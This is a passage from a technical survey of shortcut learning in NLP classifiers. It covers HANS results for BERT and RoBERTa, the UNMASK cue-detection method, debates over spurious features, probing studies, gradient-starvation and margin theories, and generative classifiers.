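Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, looked for a structural difference between the good and bad models. A model's weights can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a space with millions of dimensions. Each point has a loss, the model's average error on some data, and together these losses form a surface with valleys and ridges. Juneja and colleagues blended the weights of two of the 100 models, A and B, in varying proportions:

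θ(α) = α·θ_A + (1 − α)·θ_B, with α between 0 and 1

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights. If the blends have a much higher loss than the two original models, there is a ridge between them. The height of the barrier is the largest gap between a blend's loss and the weighted average of the originals' losses:

barrier = max over α of [L(θ(α)) − α·L(θ_A) − (1 − α)·L(θ_B)]

For example, if both models have a loss of 0.5 and the worst blend is the midpoint, with a loss of 0.8, the barrier is 0.3.

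Juneja and colleagues compared the five models that did best on HANS lexical overlap with the five that did worst. They found low loss barriers within each group and high barriers between the groups, even though they measured the loss only on MNLI. They then sorted the models into two clusters by the highest barrier on any stretch of the line between each pair. A model's position relative to the clusters predicted its HANS lexical-overlap score. Even within the better cluster, models near the edge behaved a little more like the worse ones.

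Neither cluster of models had learned the task properly. The models that resisted the lexical overlap heuristic tended to fall for the constituent heuristic, while those that did well on constituents tended to be in the other cluster. Juneja and colleagues describe one cluster as sensitive to grammatical structure and the other as treating sentences as unordered sets of words. Cluster membership poorly predicted whether a model used the subsequence heuristic.

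The difference between models that do well and badly on HANS lexical overlap arises late in the network. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, took the ten best and ten worst fine-tuned BERT models on this test and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of another. Joining two models in the early layers barely lowered MNLI accuracy. Joining them in the last quarter of the network lowered it considerably when one model was from the best group and the other from the worst, but barely when both were from the same group.

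### Newer scores

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, measured HANS again while studying ways to find and remove shortcuts. Before any such correction, BERT-base scored 52.4% overall and RoBERTa-base 74.5%, averaged over three seeds. BERT's score looks like random guessing, but it comes from being almost always right on the entailed half and almost always wrong on the other. The non-entailed half is more informative:

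| Non-entailed pairs answered correctly | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, original test | 16% | 4% | 16% |
| BERT-base, 100 seeds, mean (range) | 28% (5–55%) | 5% (1–14%) | 13% (3–24%) |
| BERT-base, 2026 | 9.5% | 1.4% | 5.3% |
| RoBERTa-base, 2026 | 80.5% | 30.2% | 40.7% |

The new BERT figures are lower than the averages for the 100 seeds but within their ranges. They come from three seeds, with a standard deviation of 9.8 points on lexical overlap, so they do not suggest that BERT has become worse.

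RoBERTa's improvement is much too large to be luck of this kind. Its design is nearly the same as BERT's, and both models learned NLI from MNLI, with its 261 counterexamples. Ravuru and Srivastava attribute the improvement to RoBERTa's stronger pretraining. If they are right, better pretraining can make up for some of what the labelled data lacks. But RoBERTa scores below 50% on subsequences and constituents, which is worse than random guessing.

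### Bowman's warning

*The Dangers of Underclaiming* (Bowman, 2021) argues that researchers often treat the failures of old models as facts about language technology in general. Bowman has also documented flaws in benchmarks he helped create, as a co-author of the 2018 paper on artifacts in SNLI and MNLI.

One of Bowman's examples is a 2017 study by Robin Jia and Percy Liang, who added distracting sentences to passages in a reading test. The F1 score of the best system they studied fell from 81 to 39. BERT later scored 64 on the same altered passages, and XLNet, a 2019 model, scored 69, but papers kept citing the 2017 result as evidence of a limitation of current systems.

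Bowman also took a random sample of ten papers on pretrained models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None of them examined a model released after the summer of 2019, and five examined only BERT. Anyone reading papers like these would compare the latest models' successes with the weaknesses of models nearly three years older.

Bowman recommends that anyone who reports a failure state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the current best, and whether the test was designed to trick it or a similar model. The original HANS paper does well by this standard. It names the exact BERT model, which was state of the art on MNLI at the time, and explains that the test targets particular heuristics. Bowman cites it as one of several surprising negative results, not as a case of underclaiming.

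Bowman especially criticizes absolute scores on test sets of examples that some model got wrong, since a low score may only reflect how people chose the examples. This objection mostly does not apply to HANS, because its templates came from ideas about grammar and the heuristics give the right answer on half of its pairs. It applies more to the Hard parts of SNLI and MNLI, which consist of examples that fastText got wrong.

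The new scores support Bowman on lexical overlap. RoBERTa gets 80.5% on the same kind of test where BERT gets 9.5%, so BERT's score does not show that fine-tuned encoders cannot tell who visited whom. The new scores give less support on the other two heuristics, where RoBERTa does better than BERT but still fails more often than not. RoBERTa is also not more robust on every task. On CivilComments, Ravuru and Srivastava found that its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, slightly below BERT's 59.0%.

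RoBERTa dates from 2019, so even the 2026 figures describe an old model. Ravuru and Srivastava had a good reason for choosing it and BERT, because earlier work had already established which shortcuts each one uses, but the choice prolongs the delay that Bowman complained about. Scores can differ greatly between encoders. On a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, BERT did slightly worse than chance, while DeBERTa, a later encoder with a similar design, reached 96%. HANS scores for BERT and RoBERTa are therefore weak evidence about DeBERTa or ModernBERT, though they remain relevant to the many classifiers that people still build on the older two.

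## How can one tell whether a model uses a cue?

Negation words are especially common in the hypotheses of MNLI's contradictions, so the cue correlates with the label in the data. The hypothesis-only classifiers showed that a model could do fairly well on such cues without seeing the premise. Neither finding shows that a particular trained model depends on negation words, in the sense that its answer would change if someone removed them and kept the meaning.

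### Models that could ignore the premise

Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, argue that a model that could use a cue does not necessarily use it. They compare the model to a human learner. Someone who has to label hypotheses without their premises must learn which words give away the label, but given both sentences, the same person might learn the task properly even though those words are still there.

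Researchers fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on SNLI twice. Accuracy was 70% with hypotheses only and 91% with both sentences. They then picked test examples that the hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly, and rewrote each premise so that the correct label changed. For example, one hypothesis says that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. The original premise contradicts this, because she is walking the ox through a green field. In the new premise, she sits on the ox in the middle of the Sahara. A model that relied on the hypothesis would keep its old answer, which is now wrong.

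They edited 300 SNLI examples, 50 for each possible change of label, and tested the RoBERTa model that sees both sentences.

| Original label | New label | RoBERTa's accuracy after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | Neutral | 76% |
| Entailment | Contradiction | 76% |
| Neutral | Entailment | 42% |
| Neutral | Contradiction | 78% |
| Contradiction | Entailment | 90% |
| Contradiction | Neutral | 78% |

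RoBERTa averages 73%, while fastText, trained on both sentences, scored only 16%. RoBERTa clearly uses the premise. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a high hypothesis-only score is a warning that models might ignore context, but does not prove that they do.

They also conclude that the model is not overgeneralizing from the cues, which is harder to accept. Its accuracy was 18 points lower on the edited examples than on the ordinary test set, and it mostly failed when an edit changed a neutral example into an entailment. The edited premises may be harder, but the old cues may also have caused some of the errors. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) covered more tasks and data sets and found that models given the full input may still rely on such cues, depending on the task and the data.

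*Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) distinguishes sensitivity tests, which make a small change that alters the correct label, from invariance tests, which change something that should make no difference. Srikanth and Rudinger ran a sensitivity test, but a model can use the premise and still depend on a cue. An invariance test that removes the cue and keeps the label can detect this dependence.

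### How UNMASK works

UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, automates both the search for cues and the invariance test. On MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of sentence pairs without their labels, from a sample of 5,000, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of Python that returns true or false for any pair, for example whether the hypothesis has more than 1.5 times as many words as the premise. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the code against the description. This produced 625 patterns, of which 172 were left after checking and merging.
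2. Fisher's exact test measures whether each pattern occurs with a label more often than chance would explain. A pattern that passes must pass again on a held-out 30% of the sample. UNMASK keeps the ten patterns that score best on a mix of strength, frequency and precision.
3. A screening step takes pairs that contain the pattern but have some other correct label. It checks whether the classifier gives them the pattern's label more often than it does when the pattern is absent.
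4. GPT-4o edits pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the correct label. The Python code confirms that the pattern has gone, and Qwen3-32B labels the new pair without knowing the intended answer. If an edit fails, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again.
5. The classifier scores both versions, and UNMASK computes the change in the probability of the pattern's label:

Δp = p(label | edited text) − p(label | original text)

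UNMASK counts a classifier as dependent on the pattern if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

The strength of a pattern in step 2 is its odds ratio. For example, one pattern requires "always", "all" or "every" in the premise and "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis. Of the pairs that fit it, 83% are contradictions, so the odds of a contradiction are about 5 to 1. For other pairs the odds are about 1 to 2, so the odds ratio is 10.

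### Which cues BERT and RoBERTa used

UNMASK confirmed nine of the ten cues for BERT-base and six for RoBERTa-base. The result for each cue was the same in all three training runs. The table lists seven of the ten cues.

| Cue | Label | Odds ratio | Average change for BERT (points) | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | −15.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Shared words exceed half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | −13.2 | Yes | Yes |
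| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | −11.1 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation word in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | −7.9 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | −6.8 | Yes | No |
| Absolute words in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | −10.1 | Yes | No |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | −7.4 | Not confirmed | Not confirmed |

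A cue's odds ratio poorly predicted how much removing the cue changed BERT's predictions. The largest change came from removing the cue "more than two shared words", even though only 39% of pairs with this cue are entailments, little more than the third expected by chance. This cue occurs in 88.5% of entailments, while the cue with the highest odds ratio occurs in 1% of contradictions.

Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that neither model exploits that rare cue, but their evidence is too thin to rule it out. They had only 27 edited pairs for it, compared with 421 for negation words, and they calculate that a test this small would detect an effect of the size they observed only about a third of the time. BERT's average fall was nearly as large as the confirmed fall for negation words. BERT also depended on the cue in the row above, which covers nearly all of the same pairs.

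### What else the edits change

UNMASK can only find cues that fit in a line of code, so it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. Its edits also tend to change more than one cue at once, because GPT-4o tries to remove all the confirmed patterns in a pair together. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that the measured change is therefore an upper bound on what each cue contributes.

Their own example shows how hard it is to make a clean edit. In the premise, both Hindu and Buddhist temples in Nepal may take the pagoda form. In the hypothesis, neither may, because no one knows this style of construction. GPT-4o's edit was supposed to remove four patterns at once, including negation in the hypothesis. But the new hypothesis, that the temples "cannot" use the form because the style is "unknown", still contains negation. The code accepted the edit because its list of negation words contains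 "can't" but not "cannot". An edit like this tests whether BERT depends on particular negation words, but gives little evidence about negation in general.

Some edits also change the meaning. A reviewer checked 100 accepted edits and found that 94 kept the correct label, including 45 of the 50 from NLI. In the five NLI failures, all borderline, the edit narrowed or softened a sentence, for example by changing "never" to "rarely". A careful reader would also be less sure of a contradiction after such a change, so part of the measured fall may be justified. Removing word overlap has a similar problem, because GPT-4o can only do it by paraphrasing, and a paraphrase may be harder to match with the premise.

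### Praise and insults

Ravuru and Srivastava also ran UNMASK on BERT classifiers for SST-2 and for IMDB, a set of longer film reviews. It selected ten cues for each data set, nearly all of them lists of sentiment words such as "awesome", "brilliant" and "fantastic". The cues' odds ratios averaged about 5. Five cues on SST-2 and eight on IMDB occurred often enough to test. UNMASK confirmed none of them, and removing them changed the label's probability by less than one point on average. These figures come from a single training run on each data set.

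The probability hardly moved, probably because the edited review still had to be favourable and so still contained praise that BERT could use. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this result because reviewers use sentiment words to express what the label records. That is a good reason not to call "awesome" spurious, but it does not explain the result. The test shows that BERT does not need those particular words to classify the review. The paper's appendix suggests that BERT has learned to ignore them, but the test does not show this. Nor does it show that BERT could handle a review that calls the trailer awesome and the film dull.

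Insults gave the opposite result, although they are as much a part of toxicity as praise is of a favourable review. On CivilComments, UNMASK confirmed all ten cues for both models, and words such as "idiot" and "stupid" had the largest effect. Removing them lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 67 points in one training run, compared with 43 to 52 points for words about race, religion or sexual orientation.

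If a comment is still toxic without the word "idiot", a good classifier should still flag it, so BERT's dependence on the word is a weakness. Treating "Muslim" as a sign of toxicity is a different mistake. UNMASK can measure how much a prediction depends on each word, but someone who understands the task has to decide which words are irrelevant to it.

### Is every single-word cue spurious?

In *Competency Problems* (2021), Gardner, Merrill and colleagues argue that in a language-understanding task, every correlation between a single word and a label is spurious. A competent reader would not judge a review by the word "amazing" alone, because it can be sarcastic or follow "not". In their ideal data set, each word is equally common under every label, so a model has to combine words to succeed. They accept that "amazing" is useful to someone who only wants accurate sentiment labels, but their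 standard is for testing whether a machine understands language.

They also explain why real data sets fall short of it. Suppose that writers start from balanced examples but discard a share *r* of the negative ones that contain "amazing". Among the remaining examples with that word, the share of positive ones is:

p(positive | "amazing") = 1/(2 − *r*)

If *r* is 0.5, two thirds of the examples with "amazing" are positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and only makes the imbalance easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues detect it with a standard statistic:

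z = (p̂ − p₀) / √[p₀(1 − p₀)/*n*]

Here *n* is how often the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences with a given label, and p₀ is the share in balanced data, which is 1/3 for SNLI. If 40% of a word's occurrences are in neutral pairs, z is about 1.4 for 100 occurrences but 14 for 10,000. The test therefore flags common words even when their imbalance is slight. The two strongest signs of "neutral" in SNLI were "for" and "to".

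To test whether a model had learned these imbalances, Gardner and colleagues gave single words to a version of ALBERT, a relative of BERT, fine-tuned on SNLI. On average, the model gave a label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the 50 words most associated with that label than for the 50 least associated. The researchers caution that one-word inputs are very unnatural and may not reflect how the model treats the same words in a sentence.

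Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, argue that balancing single words is not enough, but that balancing every combination of words would leave nothing to learn. For example, a training set might label "very good" and "not bad" as positive, and "very bad" and "not good" as negative. Each word appears equally often under both labels, but a model could memorise the pairs and then misjudge "not very good" because it contains "very good". Schwartz and Stanovsky also defend default assumptions, such as assuming that someone who receives a gift is happy when there is no other information, because that is usually true.

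*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) focuses on whether the label changes when a word is changed. Suppose that reviewers like pizza, so "pizza" predicts favourable reviews, as "amazing" does. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" in "the pizza was amazing" leaves the review favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. "Pizza" is spurious in a causal sense because it predicts the label even though changing it usually doesn't change the label.

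Eisenstein also shows that Gardner and colleagues' ideal is unlikely to be met. In a toy grammar for reviews, it requires favourable reviewers to write phrases like "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was great", and unfavourable reviewers to use negation just as often. Almost every word in real text will predict some label a little, so a correlation alone is weak evidence that a cue is harmful, and one also needs to know the task. For example, actors' names, unlike the word "awesome", are spurious cues to a film review's sentiment because swapping them should not change the sentiment, even though they may predict it.

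### Cues that a good model needs

"Not" is a harder case, because NLI models misuse it but cannot do without it. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe each cue by two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that the label would change if something else replaced the cue.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cue to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

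A director's name scores low on both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" scores high on necessity, since deleting it from a contradiction often removes the contradiction, but low on sufficiency, since many sentences with "not" contradict nothing. Word overlap also scores high on necessity and low on sufficiency. A good model uses cues like "not" and word overlap together with the rest of the text, and goes wrong only if it uses them alone.

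This makes dependence harder to test. For a director's name, one can swap the name and check whether the prediction changes. For word overlap, one has to keep the overlap and change the relation between the sentences, which may introduce other difficulties. Joshi and colleagues compared non-entailed pairs with high overlap from HANS with similar pairs from MNLI's own test data. BERT-base scored 12.9% on the HANS pairs and 82.5% on the MNLI pairs, while RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% and 93.6%.

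HANS contains passives and words like "probably" used in ways that are rare in MNLI, so the overlap rule may not explain all of BERT's failures on HANS. But the MNLI pairs may be too easy, since a negation in the premise reveals the label in about half of the training pairs that break the overlap rule. BERT's reliance on overlap probably lies between the two results.

### Attention heads that react to a name

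An actor's name is a convenient cue for studying a shortcut inside a network because it is clearly irrelevant and easy to replace. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) put one actor's name into some favourable IMDB reviews and another's into some unfavourable ones. They trained GPT-2, an early text generator, to classify reviews as favourable or unfavourable.

The planted names appeared in only 0.3% of the training reviews. Even so, accuracy on favourable test reviews fell from 84% with the original names to 54% with the "bad" actor's name. On unfavourable reviews, it fell from 70% to 33% with the "good" actor's name.

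A layer's attention operation has several heads, which work in parallel and can each draw on different tokens. To find the heads responsible, Eshuijs and colleagues ran the model on a review with the bad actor's name, then with a random name of the same length. They repeated the first run with one component's output copied from the second and measured how much the difference between the two label scores changed.

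Three attention heads in late layers stood out, one far more than the others. That head attended more to the planted name than to random names, and its output pushed the prediction towards the label associated with that name. Eshuijs and colleagues call this a premature decision because the head favours a label without processing the context.

They checked how much of the shortcut this explained by copying signals in the opposite direction. Accuracy on favourable reviews was 83.1% with a random name and 63.5% with the bad actor's name. When they kept the random name but copied in the bad actor's signals along the path from an early layer through these heads, accuracy was 72.1%, so the path accounts for a little over half of the fall. GPT-2 reads only from left to right, so BERT may process such names differently.

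### When the heuristics appear in BERT

In *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025) studied BERT-large with probes, small classifiers trained on a network's internal vectors to find out what information the vectors contain. They fine-tuned BERT on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI pairs and measured how well a probe could recover the correct labels of MNLI and HANS pairs from the vectors. A lower score on HANS would suggest that the HANS heuristics had shaped the vectors.

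Before BERT was fine-tuned, the probe scored 59% on MNLI and 61% on HANS. Scores this close to chance are weak evidence, but pretrained DeBERTa, whose vectors are more informative, also had a slightly higher score on HANS (70%) than on MNLI (68%). BERT's HANS score was still slightly higher after fine-tuning on 100 pairs. Between 1,000 and 8,000 pairs it dropped sharply while the MNLI score rose, and at 16,000 the probe scored 86% on MNLI and 72% on HANS. The gap was largest in the last five of BERT-large's 24 layers.

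The heuristics therefore seem to come from fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux cannot fully explain the sharp drop. They took their main measurements in the second-to-last layer, and the drop was smaller in the final layer.

Even after 16,000 pairs, the vectors held a good deal of information about the correct HANS labels. A probe shows what information a classifier could use, which may differ from what it does use. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (2025) found that probing models for syntax does not explain how well they do on targeted syntax tests.

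Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to bridge this gap by training one probe for the label and another for the cue, and comparing their weights:

alignment = |cos(w_label, w_cue)|

Alignment is 0 if the two probes use unrelated directions in the vectors and 1 if they use the same one. Singh fine-tuned two small text generators as sentiment classifiers, with a planted cue in 99% of the training examples. When negative texts were in capitals and positive ones in lower case, alignment was high, and Gemma 3 1B scored 60.2% on ordinary text. When the cue was a prefix, "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:", a probe could easily detect it, but alignment was low, and Gemma scored 84.2% on the same kind of text.

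The other model, Llama 3.2 1B, fits this account less well. Its alignment for the speaker prefix was also low, but it did about 30 points worse on texts without the prefix than on texts with it. This gap is twice the one for word overlap on MNLI, where its alignment was higher.

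## Why does fine-tuning learn shortcuts, and would a generative classifier avoid them?

McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned 100 BERT models on MNLI, and none reliably rejected false entailments with high word overlap, although MNLI contains some pairs that contradict the rule that high overlap means entailment. Part of the reason is that cross-entropy training changes the model less and less in response to examples it already classifies correctly.

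### Ninety reviews and ten exceptions

Suppose a training set has 100 film reviews, half of them favourable, and each review names one of two directors. In 90 of the reviews, the director's name matches the label, meaning that the review is favourable if it names the first director and unfavourable if it names the second. The critic's verdict, which the classifier should use, matches the label in all 100.

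When the classifier gives a review's correct label probability p, cross-entropy pushes it towards that label with strength 1 − p. This is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.1 at p = 0.9 and only 0.01 at p = 0.99. The total push on a feature is the sum of the pushes from reviews where it points to the correct label, minus those from reviews where it points to the wrong one.

Before training, p is 0.5 for every review. The pull on the name's weight is 90 × 0.5 − 10 × 0.5 = 40, and the pull on the verdict's weight is 100 × 0.5 = 50, so the verdict's weight would grow faster if both were equally easy to use. But the verdict is harder to use, because it can depend on negation, irony and comparison, while a name is a single token. We can represent this difference by making the name's signal five times as large. The pull on its weight is then 200, and each change in that weight has five times the effect on the score,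 so the name's influence on the score at first grows 20 times as fast as the verdict's.

The table gives a simplified version of what can happen next.

| Stage | p for the 90 | p for the ten exceptions | Pull on the verdict from the 90 | Pull from the ten | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.5 | 0.5 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Classifier has fitted the name | 0.9 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| It has memorised the exceptions | 0.9 | 0.99 | 9 | 0.1 | 9.1 |
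| It relies on the name even more | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |

In the second row, relying more on the name would not lower the loss further, because the pull from the 90 reviews (90 × 0.1) exactly balances the opposite pull from the ten exceptions (10 × 0.9). The verdict still has a pull of 18, half of it from the exceptions. A classifier could lower its loss by learning to read the verdict, but it could also do so by memorising an odd phrase in each exception. Once it has memorised the exceptions, almost nothing pulls against the name, and the pull on the verdict falls to a fiftieth of what it was.

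Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, ran nearly this experiment on artificial data, with a cue that matched 90% of labels and had five times the scale of the real feature. They trained one model on inputs containing only the cue and the real feature, and another on inputs that also contained random noise unique to each example. Both models fitted their training data perfectly. The first model initially learned the cue, then switched to the real feature to fit the exceptions, and it classified new exceptions correctly. The second used the noise to memorise the exceptions and kept relying on the cue.

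Bayat and colleagues also prove that, with enough training data, a linear classifier of this kind follows the cue on almost every new example. The cue has to match only slightly more than half of the training labels, provided it is strong enough and the noise has enough dimensions.

Even a small model can memorise the exceptions. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear model with 300 weights on 1,000 examples, again with a cue that was right 90% of the time and a real feature that was always right. The model got every training example right. On new examples, it scored about 90% where the cue was right and about 30% where it was wrong.

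### Why the network prefers the cue

The shrinking pull in the table is an example of gradient starvation, a term from Tachet des Combes, Pezeshki and colleagues (2018), in *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*. In their analysis, frequent features slow down the learning of rare ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, later defined it more generally. If s₁ is the strength of feature 1 in the data and z₂ is how strongly the trained network responds to feature 2, then feature 1 starves feature 2 when

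dz₂/d(s₁²) < 0

Making the first feature stronger leaves the network less responsive to the second. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that this happens in a simplified network whenever the two features interact during training and the first is stronger. They compare it to learning from a chess book that marks every best move with a red arrow, where a student who has learned to follow the arrows has no further incentive to learn chess.

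Gradient starvation explains why learning stops, but not what made the cue stronger. Researchers have proposed simplicity, a preference for large margins, and availability as explanations.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of standard training to find simple models. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) counts a feature as simpler if a boundary based on it needs fewer straight pieces to separate the labels. The networks in the paper used only the simplest feature. Shuffling that feature across examples reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the others made essentially no difference. The networks were still biased toward the simplest feature when it was less reliable than the more complex ones.

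The margin account relies on a theorem about linear models. An example's margin is its score in the direction of the correct label. If a linear model can fit all its training data, gradient descent on cross-entropy slowly approaches the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1. This favours a cue with a large signal, because a cue ten times as large as the real feature needs only a tenth of the weight to give the same margin. Puli and colleagues prove that when exceptions are few and the noise has many dimensions, a model with these smallest weights relies more on the cue than on the real feature and uses the noise to fit the exceptions.

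However, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, show that large margins are not enough by themselves. If every example with the same label and cue is identical, the maximum-margin solution ignores the cue. In real data the examples vary, and a model needs larger weights to fit all of them than to fit only the exceptions. Let w_all and w_min be the sizes of the weights needed for these two jobs when the model uses only real features. If the cue takes the values 1 and −1, its weight is at least

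1 − 2√(w_min/w_all)

If w_min is 4% of w_all, for example, the cue's weight is at least 0.6.

Nagarajan and colleagues also found that training is slow to remove the cue's influence even where the maximum-margin solution gives the cue no weight. The first steps raise the cue's weight, and the later gradients are too small to bring it down quickly. Its influence relative to the real feature falls roughly as 1/ln(t), where t is the training time, so halving the influence that remains after 1,000 steps would take about a million steps.

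Shah and colleagues found that their networks chose the simple feature even though this gave a smaller margin. This seems to contradict the margin account, but they measured margins in the input. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that the theorems concern the network's internal features, where the margin can be large even if a small change to the input would flip the answer.

Puli and colleagues' explanation suggests a remedy, which is to train for equal margins on all examples. In their linear task, any model with equal margins uses only the real feature. But Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that a cue can still dominate when training controls the margins, so a preference for large margins cannot be the only cause. They study data that falls into clusters, with most examples in clusters that share the cue. For linear networks trained on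 squared error instead of cross-entropy, with clusters in unrelated directions, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

πm/(v + πm²)

Here π is the cluster's share of the data, m is its centre's distance from zero, and v is the average variance within clusters. With m = 1 and v = 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.31 and one with 5% gets 0.05. If v is 0.01, the weights are 0.98 and 0.83. Large clusters therefore dominate mainly when examples within a cluster vary a lot, as natural texts do.

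Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, object that "strength" in the theory of gradient starvation mixes up a feature's predictivity, or how reliably it indicates the label, with its availability, or how easily a model can extract it. They varied the two separately. When a cue's signal was 64 times as large as the real feature's, a network with hidden layers relied too much on the cue, even though the cue was right 85% of the time and the real feature 90%. Deeper networks relied on the cue even more.

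Hermann and colleagues' linear models were nearly unbiased, unlike the one Puli and colleagues trained. This is probably because Hermann and colleagues' inputs contained only the cue and the real feature, so a linear model had no noise it could use to memorise exceptions. Their theoretical result for linear networks also assumes very little variance, and in that case Lim and colleagues' formula gives small and large clusters similar weights.

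### What pretraining changes

Most of these experiments used artificial data or images, and most of the networks started from random weights. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found that such networks tend to favour whichever feature is easiest to decode before training, sometimes over a more predictive one. A fine-tuned classifier starts from a pretrained encoder, so pretraining has already changed which features are easy to decode. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Lovering and colleagues showed in 2021 that they could predict a feature's influence on a model's decisions from how easily it could be extracted after pretraining and how much evidence for it the fine-tuning data contained.

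Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) measured the benefit on two tasks in *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*. They trained models on MNLI and tested them on HANS. They also trained models to recognise paraphrases among questions from Quora and tested them on PAWS, whose pairs share almost all their words but can differ in meaning. One such pair is "Are all dogs smart or can some be dumb?" and "Are all dogs dumb or can some be smart?"

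| Model | MNLI | HANS | PAWS (Quora) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, no pretraining | 67.9% | 49.9% | 40.6% |
| BERT-base | 84.5% | 62.5% | 36.1% |
| BERT-large | 86.2% | 71.4% | 40.1% |
| RoBERTa-base | 87.4% | 74.1% | 42.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.1% | 77.1% | 39.5% |

Pretraining greatly improved performance on HANS. To find out why, Tu and colleagues removed MNLI's non-entailed pairs in order of word overlap, starting with the highest. They counted 727 such pairs with complete overlap, while McCoy and colleagues had found 261. After they removed 6.4% of the training data this way, most pretrained models scored close to chance on HANS. Removing the same number of pairs at random lowered their scores only slightly.

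The models did not learn from pretraining alone that the overlap rule was wrong. They needed counterexamples, but they could learn more from a few of them than an untrained network could. RoBERTa-large depended slightly less on the counterexamples than the other models. In the example of the 100 reviews, pretraining makes it more likely that the classifier will learn from the ten exceptions to rely on verdicts.

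The timing also fits the gradient account. BERT-base's accuracy on MNLI levelled off after about three passes through the data, but its accuracy on HANS kept rising until about the tenth. The loss on high-overlap counterexamples in the training set took more than 15 passes to approach zero. Accuracy on similar pairs outside the training set also rose late, so BERT was not simply memorising the exceptions. A developer who stops training when MNLI accuracy levels off would miss most of this improvement.

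Pretraining hardly helped on PAWS, even though the Quora data contains 247 counterexamples with identical words. PAWS sentences are longer and grammatically more complicated than those in HANS. When Tu and colleagues trained models directly on about 12,000 examples from each test, all of them quickly reached 100% on HANS, but reaching 90% on PAWS was difficult. The number of counterexamples a model needs therefore depends on how hard the real distinction is to learn.

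### Classifying by explaining the text

A discriminative classifier has little reason to keep learning once it can separate the labels. A generative classifier has a different job, which is to learn how probable each text is under each label. It then uses Bayes' rule:

p(label | text) ∝ p(text | label) × p(label)

The last term is the label's overall frequency. To build such a classifier from a text generator, a developer puts a label token in front of every training text and trains the model to predict the words that follow. To classify a new text, the developer runs it through the model once with each label in front and adds up the log-probabilities of the text's words each time. The classifier predicts the label with the highest total, after any adjustment for how common each label is.

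*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) argues that having to predict the whole text forces a model to learn every feature of it. For example, a model that has to predict a whole review cannot learn only the director's name.

But a model that learns every feature still learns the cue. If a name is nine times as common in favourable reviews as in unfavourable ones, an accurate generative classifier multiplies the odds of "favourable" by nine when the name appears. Li and colleagues accept that the model learns both shortcut and genuine features, and expect it to give more weight to whichever matches the label more consistently. If a generative and a discriminative classifier both fitted the training distribution perfectly, Bayes' rule would make their predictions identical, so any advantage must come from how they learn from limited data.

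Li and colleagues tested the idea on four image data sets and one text data set, CivilComments. The generative classifiers had the best accuracy on the worst group or on shifted data in all five. They trained every text model from scratch. The first three models in the table have the same left-to-right architecture and number of parameters.

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
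| Predicts only the label | 91.4% | 35.7% |
| Predicts the text, then the label | 91.7% | 35.4% |
| Generative: given the label, predicts the text | 79.8% | 61.4% |
| Encoder, standard training | 90.6% | 53.3% |
| Encoder, equal numbers of toxic and non-toxic comments | 90.1% | 58.1% |

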